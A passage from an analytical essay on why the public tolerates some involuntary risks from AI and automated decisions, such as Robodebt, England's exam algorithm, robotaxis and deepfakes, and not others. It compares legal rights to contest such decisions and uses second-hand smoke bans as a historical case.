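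In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, and did so for even longer. The authority often made parents repay a full year's benefit because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 a risk-scoring model helped select applications for checks, and one factor it used was whether the applicant was Dutch. The harshest treatment ended in 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Of the three systems, only the Dutch one resembled what people now call AI, but all three made or shaped decisions about people who could not opt out.

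### Why four days in one country and years in another

Lack of choice cannot explain why Robodebt took longer to end, because its victims had as little choice as the pupils. If anything, Robodebt should have ended first, since many of its victims were poorer and faced debt collectors.

Each pupil could find out from a teacher what grade the school had given them, and if that was a B, a C from the algorithm looked unjust. Robodebt claimants had only a letter from the government and a vague memory of what they had earned several years before, and many assumed that the agency was right.

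Ministers could also replace Ofqual's grades with teachers' grades over a weekend, and had to act fast because universities were filling their places. Scotland had just abandoned a similar model, a week after its results came out. Australia's government, by contrast, had counted on Robodebt to recover more than a billion dollars, so stopping it would leave the budget short. The visibility of the harm and the political influence of the people affected also differed, which probably mattered too. With so few cases, it is impossible to say how much of the delay each factor explains.

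The exam scandal arguably gives the direction claim some support. Pupils accept disappointing grades every year when they have sat the exam themselves, and sitting it gives them some control over the grade, even though they have little choice about taking it. But exam grades are also usually based on each pupil's own work, while the model's grades were based partly on other people's. Pupils would have had reason to resent that even if they had volunteered to be graded by the model.

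### Rights to refuse and to contest

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly let people contest the results of automated decisions about them, but have been much more hesitant to let them refuse the system. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, comes closest to a right of refusal. Since 2018, its Article 22 has let people refuse a decision made about them by a machine alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if another law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still have a human review the decision and can contest it.

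The word "alone" excludes many decisions, since a recruiter who glances at a ranked list has arguably made the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that seriously affects them.

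In the United States, California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Colorado signed that state's act on 14 May 2026, according to the Digital Policy Alert. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two sets of rules. California's cover only software that replaces human decisions, and only in businesses that are larger or handle a lot of personal data. Colorado's cover organisations of any size and any tool that has more than a trivial influence on the outcome.

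| | EU data protection law | California, from January 2027 | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | Yes, if no human is involved | Yes, to each person | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Right to refuse | Yes, apart from contracts, legal authority and consent | Yes, unless the business offers a human appeal or an exception applies | No |
| Human review afterwards | Yes, for contracts and consent | Yes, if the business offers it instead of an opt-out | Yes, after an unfavourable decision |

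The exceptions remove much of the protection that the table appears to show. In California, an employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The typical rejected applicant may therefore have neither right. In Colorado, people can correct wrong facts about themselves, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that they cannot correct the scores and predictions the software derives from those facts. The act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, also exempts tools used only to summarise or organise information for a human to review, although such a tool could still ruin an application by leaving out its best part.

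Colorado's attorney general has promised to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Crenshaw writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, which wants at least a year's delay.

There seems to be no official count of how often Europeans use Article 22, and the American rights have not taken effect. Low use would not show that people are content, since many do not know a machine was involved. Colorado's act may reduce that problem. According to *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the act, an organisation that turns someone down has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. People who missed the public notice would then learn about the system in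 time to ask for a human review.

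## Other explanations of what the public tolerates

Lack of choice cannot explain why England's exam algorithm lasted days and Robodebt lasted years. The main rival explanations are unequal benefits, lack of control, intent, distrust, the visibility of the victim and political power. Several come from writers on law and ethics who argued about what people ought to tolerate. Using them to predict what people do tolerate assumes that the public roughly shares these writers' sense of fairness.

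### Who gains from the risk

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that victims deserve compensation for harm from non-reciprocal risks, which are greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they impose in return. The owner of an aircraft endangers the people living under its path, who pose no comparable risk to it. Two aircraft flying near each other impose the same risk on each other, so neither owner owes the other anything unless one was careless.

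One of Fletcher's examples is a Minnesota case from 1910. A captain kept his ship tied to a dock during a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The court agreed that putting to sea would have been foolhardy, but still ruled for the dock's owner. In Fletcher's view, the ship exposed the dock to a risk that the dock did not pose in return. If two ships had tied up to the same buoy and scraped each other, neither owner would have had a claim.

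Reciprocity and lack of choice give different predictions for driverless cars. Drivers and pedestrians are equally unable to refuse to share the road with a robotaxi, but drivers endanger its passengers and pedestrians hardly do. If reciprocity matters to people, drivers should object less than pedestrians. That would explain why pedestrians were more reluctant than drivers in the road-sharing study described earlier, but not why they were also more reluctant than cyclists, who are little danger to anyone in a car.

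Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason for Fletcher's principle and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who gets the benefits. The ability to avoid a risk is close to what most people mean by choice, so this objection partly supports the voluntariness account.

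In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) focuses on benefits. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks what can override it. If a larger total benefit were enough to justify a risk, a factory could endanger its neighbours for the profit of people far away. But requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed would end all traffic, because a resident of Stockholm gains nothing from a particular stranger's driving.

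Hansson's solution is a fair exchange of risks. You may endanger me by driving because I may endanger you in the same way, and we both gain from being able to drive. People can also exchange different risks. Someone who lives beside a factory might never use its product but still use one made by a second factory, whose neighbours buy from the first. Hansson adds that the exchange must be equitable. Otherwise the rule would permit a society in which workers in dangerous jobs are only slightly better off than they would be outside that society, while a protected class enjoys most of the gains.

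By this standard, a pedestrian who never rides in a robotaxi could still accept it if it replaced more dangerous drivers. A woman in a sexual deepfake gets nothing in exchange. Job applicants may benefit from quicker or fairer decisions, but an applicant whom the software always marks down only loses. If the public thinks as Hansson does, people should become more tolerant of robotaxis when they learn that the cars hit fewer pedestrians, even though they still cannot refuse the risk. Liu and colleagues told people how safe a self-driving taxi was, but asked about riding in it rather than encountering it as a pedestrian.

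### Control, intent and trust

*Science, Values, and Risk* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997) lists lack of control separately from involuntariness among the reasons people dislike a risk. Ratings of the two usually rise and fall together, so the useful cases are those where only one is present, such as a robotaxi ride, which passengers choose but do not control. If choice is what matters, passengers should tolerate more risk than pedestrians do, but if control is what matters, they should tolerate about as much as pedestrians and less than people who drive themselves. The studies of driverless taxis fit control better, since people wanted extra safety even for rides they would choose, though the statistical analysis in one of them pointed to trust.

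Fletcher's theory also covers intent. Careful drivers impose roughly equal risks on one another, but reckless drivers and people who mean to cause harm impose more. Blame would therefore make people much less tolerant of a sexual deepfake than of an equally serious injury from a driverless car. In the payment studies, blame affected respondents' answers more reliably than choice did. But intent alone does not determine how seriously people take a harm, because most of Crest's respondents thought phone theft did more harm than sexual deepfakes, and both are deliberate.

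A company may be to blame for a risk without intending any particular injury. Hansson observes that supporters of nuclear energy point out how small its risks are, while opponents object to risking a catastrophe at all. The same disagreement can arise over an AI image editor. Its maker can point out that only a small share of requests are abusive, and a critic can reply that the company released it knowing some would be.

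Trust differs because it depends on who runs the system. Most people cannot check a company's estimate of a risk, so they have to judge the company. Kunreuther and Slovic report that distrust of institutions is strongly linked to thinking risks are unacceptably high and to campaigning against those risks. The link does not show which comes first, since people who already dislike a proposed incinerator may then distrust whoever proposes it.

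Public acceptance of a waste site can depend heavily on how the decision is made. In the 1980s, 28 of the 34 solid-waste incinerators proposed for California were cancelled or postponed. Some state governments tried to overrule local opposition, but this often backfired in the courts or at elections. Kunreuther and Slovic recommend giving communities the power to investigate a plan, negotiate its terms and refuse it, and they cite evidence that this approach has helped some projects succeed. They think more technical analysis would not resolve such disputes and might make them worse.

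If trust in the company decides what the public tolerates, people should react differently to identical cars from a company they trust and one they don't. California's suspension of Cruise is a poor test of this because the crash was unusually gruesome and the company's alleged secrecy was only one of the state's reasons for acting.

### Victims nobody can identify

Hansson illustrates the importance of visibility with three imaginary chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a rare liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify the five victims and tell them what caused it. The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15. Researchers can detect the increase, but cannot tell which five patients would otherwise have stayed well. The third raises the number of lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, an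 increase that looks like chance.

Societies often spend far more to save people they can identify, such as trapped miners, than to save the same number of unknown people through prevention. If identifiability also drives tolerance of AI harms, we would expect people to accept more harm from systems whose victims are anonymous than from systems whose victims are identifiable, even when neither group chose the risk.

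Hiring software can resemble the third chemical. Suppose that, among qualified applicants from a certain group, it lowers the share who get interviews from 10.5 to 10 per cent. Of 1,000 such applicants, 900 are rejected, and five of them would have had an interview without the software. None of the 900 can tell whether they are one of the five. By contrast, pupils in England in 2020 could compare the algorithm's grade with their teacher's.

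The visibility of victims affects tolerance in two ways that are easy to confuse. A named victim may win strangers' sympathy, which changes what people will accept. Victims who can identify their own injury can also complain about it. The five applicants don't know they were harmed, so their silence isn't evidence that they tolerate it.

### Political power and domination

Even victims who know about a harm may be unable to stop it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies £10 million each and save a million people £100 each. The public would gain £100 million and the companies would lose £50 million. But each company has good reason to pay for lobbyists, while each member of the public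 has little reason even to write a letter, because they would get the £100 from the rule whether or not they wrote. The rule may therefore fail even though most people want it.

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) make a related argument about AI. They distinguish between those who decide on a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. A lone climber has all three roles. When a company decides on a risk and benefits from it while somebody else is exposed, that person depends on the company to manage the risk well. The company has less reason to be careful, because it will not suffer the injury itself.

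Dependence is not always objectionable. Patients depend on surgeons, but surgeons have to answer for what they do. Drawing on republican political theory, Douglas and colleagues say that dependence becomes domination when the decision-maker's power is arbitrary, meaning that no effective and commonly known rules or procedures limit it. On this view, a robotaxi's passengers are dependent but not dominated, because they chose the ride and the company is accountable to them. Other road users can stop the company from operating on their streets only by campaigning for a ban, so its power over them is arbitrary except where traffic law limits it.

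The argument treats lack of choice as a political problem, but robotaxi companies are more constrained than it implies, at least in California, where pedestrians had a regulator that could ban Waymo from freeways within days. People depicted in sexual deepfakes and Robodebt claimants had far less protection, so they were much more dominated than the pedestrians, even though none of these people could refuse.

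Domination is a serious problem for Starr's method. The less victims know about a harm, and the less power they have to end it, the longer it may last and the more acceptable it will look in the accident record. Fischhoff says an analyst would first have to find out whether people know the risk exists, how large they think it is, and whether they have any way to object or the energy to do so. He would give the most weight to past decisions that people made carefully, with good information and without coercion. He warns that basing standards on involuntary decisions means treating whatever people "have been forced to accept" as acceptable.

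Fischhoff instead proposes that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which can justify a project if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if the losers are never compensated. A robotaxi service could pass Fischhoff's test if it made the streets safer for everyone. An app for making sexual deepfakes would fail because its risks outweigh its benefits for the people it depicts.

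He would have representative panels of citizens, somewhat like juries, take time to consider which trade-offs are acceptable, and regulators would apply their standards. He does not want to give everyone a veto, because people could then demand as much compensation as a company was able to pay. The panels would disregard extreme attitudes, both of people who would do almost anything to avoid a risk and of people who enjoy it. This makes the test practical, but it could leave someone with unusual fears exposed to a risk they find intolerable.

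### Second-hand smoke

Nonsmokers never chose to breathe second-hand smoke, yet the public became much less tolerant of it within a few decades. Their exposure was involuntary throughout, so involuntariness alone cannot explain the change.

American states had restricted smoking before, but for other reasons. According to *Policies Restricting Smoking in Public Places and the Workplace* (1986), a chapter of a report by the US Surgeon General, early laws aimed to prevent fires or were part of a moral crusade against cigarettes. A dozen states banned cigarettes at the crusade's height, but all had repealed the bans by 1927. Laws to protect nonsmokers came much later. The Surgeon General first identified second-hand smoke as a health risk in 1972. Arizona restricted smoking in several public places in 1973, Connecticut in restaurants in 1974, and Minnesota in most public places in 1975. The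 share of Americans living in states with some restriction rose from 8 per cent in 1971 to 80 per cent in 1986.

The bans then became stricter. In 1987, Congress prohibited smoking on flights of two hours or less, according to Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights' *Pivotal Events in Smokefree Movement History*. In 2004, Ireland became the first country with a comprehensive law against smoking in enclosed workplaces and public places, according to *Assessing public support for extending smoke-free policies beyond enclosed public places*. Tsai, Homa and colleagues report in *Exposure to Secondhand Smoke Among Nonsmokers* that the share of American nonsmokers exposed to second-hand smoke fell from 87.5 per cent in 1988 to 25.2 per cent in 2014.

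Public opinion changed too, though not always at the same time as beliefs about the danger. The table combines figures from Gallup (2001) and Gallup's *Americans Want Smoking Off the Menu at Restaurants* (2010).

| Share of Americans | 1987 | 1994 | 1997 | 2001 | 2007 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted a total ban in restaurants | under 20% | – | – | 44% | 54% | 59% |
| Thought second-hand smoke very harmful | – | 36% | 55% | slightly under 55% | – | 55% |
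| Smoked | 30% | – | – | – | – | 22% |

The decline in smoking explains little of the rise in support for bans. Smoking fell by eight points, so even if every nonsmoker and no smoker had wanted a ban, the decline would have added only eight points of support, and support rose by about 40. The wording of the poll question matters more. Also in 1987, 55 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they favoured a ban in all public places, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Support was much lower on the restaurant question, probably because it offered separate smoking areas as a compromise.

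New information probably explains part of the change. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Secondary Smoking, Individual Rights, and Public Space*, the 1986 report turned second-hand smoke from an annoyance into a measurable danger, with sustained exposure equivalent to smoking about two cigarettes a day. But people were no more likely to believe the smoke was very harmful in 2010 than in 1997, while support for restaurant bans rose by 15 points between 2001 and 2010. In 2005, Gallup suggested that public culture had moved in the same direction as the laws.

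Surveys from before and after national bans support that suggestion. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* found that 53 per cent of French smokers supported smoke-free restaurants before the law, 77 per cent a year after it and 88 per cent five years after it. *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand* reports that smokers' support for smoke-free bars rose from 22 to 42 per cent in the five months around the start of that country's law. If laws can change opinion this much, even among the people they restrict, an analyst cannot treat a country's present tolerance as the fixed preference that Starr's method requires.

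Political organisation also mattered. By the mid-1970s, nonsmokers had formed a movement that claimed rights. A lawyer quoted in Bunk's *Nonsmokers, Unite!* compared them to other groups that had used the law to win protection, and complained of the "forced inhalation" of other people's smoke. Tobacco companies saw the danger early and, according to *Lifting the smokescreen*, thought the issue of passive smoking threatened them even more than the harm to smokers did.

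The results fit Olson's theory only in part. Of the six main tobacco-producing states, three had no smoking restrictions in 1986 and the other three had weak laws. But San Francisco's voters approved a smoking law in 1983 despite an expensive industry campaign, and nonsmokers eventually won almost everywhere. Olson would expect a large, scattered group like nonsmokers to lose to a small, rich one.

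Visibility explains this case poorly. Tolerance of second-hand smoke fell even though most of its victims are as anonymous as those of Hansson's third chemical. Doctors can rarely prove that a nonsmoker's lung cancer came from other people's cigarettes.

People also did not object most to smoke where it was hardest to avoid. In 2001 a total ban had more support for restaurants (44 per cent) than for workplaces (38 per cent), even though most people can skip a restaurant more easily than their job. Perhaps people thought a separate smoking room would work better in an office, or disliked smoke most while eating. Separate areas also made smoke easier to avoid over the years. If people objected mainly to having no choice, these areas should have satisfied them, although smoke drifts between the areas in a small restaurant.

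Still, the history of smoking contains some of the best evidence for the direction claim. Hansson cites evidence that smokers have up to a 50 per cent chance of dying early because of the habit. Governments mostly responded by encouraging smokers to quit, but they banned smoking around other people, whose risk was much smaller. Bayer and Colgrove (2002) explain this difference in *Science, politics, and ideology in the campaign against environmental tobacco smoke*. They argue that Americans' hostility to paternalism made it hard to restrict smoking for smokers' own good, so campaigners emphasised the harm to bystanders, at first on incomplete evidence.

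Those campaigners also hoped that the bans would make cigarettes less acceptable and reduce smoking. Some support for the bans may therefore have come from concern for smokers or dislike of the habit. Hansson's account predicts the same difference in treatment, because smokers enjoy their cigarettes and bystanders get no benefit from the smoke. Bystanders' lack of choice gave campaigners a persuasive argument throughout, but new evidence, organisation and the laws themselves were needed to change what people would tolerate.

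### Where the predictions separate

The table applies each explanation to the three kinds of AI harm. Its last column gives the comparison that would best distinguish each explanation from lack of choice.

| Explanation | Driverless cars | Sexual deepfakes | Automated decisions | Where it separates from lack of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of choice | Less tolerance of pedestrians' risk than passengers' | Very low tolerance | Low tolerance unless people can opt out | – |
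| Unequal benefit | Pedestrians accept cars that make streets safer | Very low tolerance | People accept systems that treat them better | Imposed systems that help the people exposed |
| Lack of control | Passengers nearly as demanding as pedestrians | Very low tolerance | More tolerance if people can correct the result | Robotaxi passengers |
| Intent and blame | Some tolerance of honest accidents | Lowest tolerance | Anger at deployers who ignore warnings | Deepfakes compared with equally grave car injuries |
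| Distrust | Depends on the company | Depends partly on the platform | Depends on the employer or agency | The same system under different operators |
| Visibility | Strong reaction to a named victim | Strong reaction once the image surfaces | Weak reaction to unexplained rejections | Known and unknown victims of the same software |
| Political power | Fast action where companies need permits | Slow action until victims organise | Slow action for poor or scattered victims | Harms that persist although most people oppose them |

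Sexual deepfakes provoke the strongest condemnation, but they are the worst case for comparing these explanations because nearly all of them predict that reaction. The depicted person has no choice, benefit or control, and the maker usually acts on purpose. Driverless cars and automated decisions are more informative, since a passenger can choose to ride without controlling the car, and an applicant can benefit from software they didn't choose.

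The political power explanation differs from the others because it predicts what governments allow, not what people approve of. It can therefore be true alongside any of them. For example, governments' slow response to sexual deepfakes may be due to the victims' lack of political influence, even though the public objected strongly.

There may be no single explanation of what the public tolerates. Kunreuther and Slovic compare risk to a game. Games may have opponents, time limits or ways of winning, but no single feature is essential to all of them. Similarly, choice, intent and fairness may each matter for some risks and not others. This view is plausible, but it is hard to disprove unless researchers say beforehand which feature should matter in which case.

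### What choice usually brings with it

The best defence of voluntariness is that choice affects what people tolerate through the other factors. People who freely take up skiing usually know that it is dangerous, enjoy it, can pick an easier slope and can stop, so choice has given them information, benefit and control. If a researcher holds those three constant and finds that choice makes no further difference, choice may still matter, because the analysis has excluded the effects it has through them.

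Suppose people tolerate more risk from activities they can stop at any time, and they can usually stop the activities they chose. A study that compares only activities with the same degree of control will find no effect of choice. But choice would still affect tolerance through control, because people who lost the choice would normally lose the control too and become less tolerant.

The waste-site negotiations fit this reply. A town with the right to refuse a site can demand information, inspections and a share of the benefits before it agrees. Without that right, it would have to rely on the developer's goodwill for all of them. Sunstein suspects that "involuntary" often stands for something else, such as how difficult or expensive a risk is to avoid. This is less damaging to the distinction if the reply is right, because having no easy or affordable way to avoid a risk is part of what it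 means to lack a choice.

The reply is weaker for AI because choice often doesn't bring these things with it. Robotaxi passengers choose the ride but get no control over the car, and job applicants choose to apply without learning how the software will judge them. A regulator can also give pedestrians safer streets, or give rejected applicants an explanation and a human review, without giving either group the power to refuse. If tolerance rises when people get these protections but still have no choice, then people want the protections themselves, and the voluntariness account identifies only their usual source.
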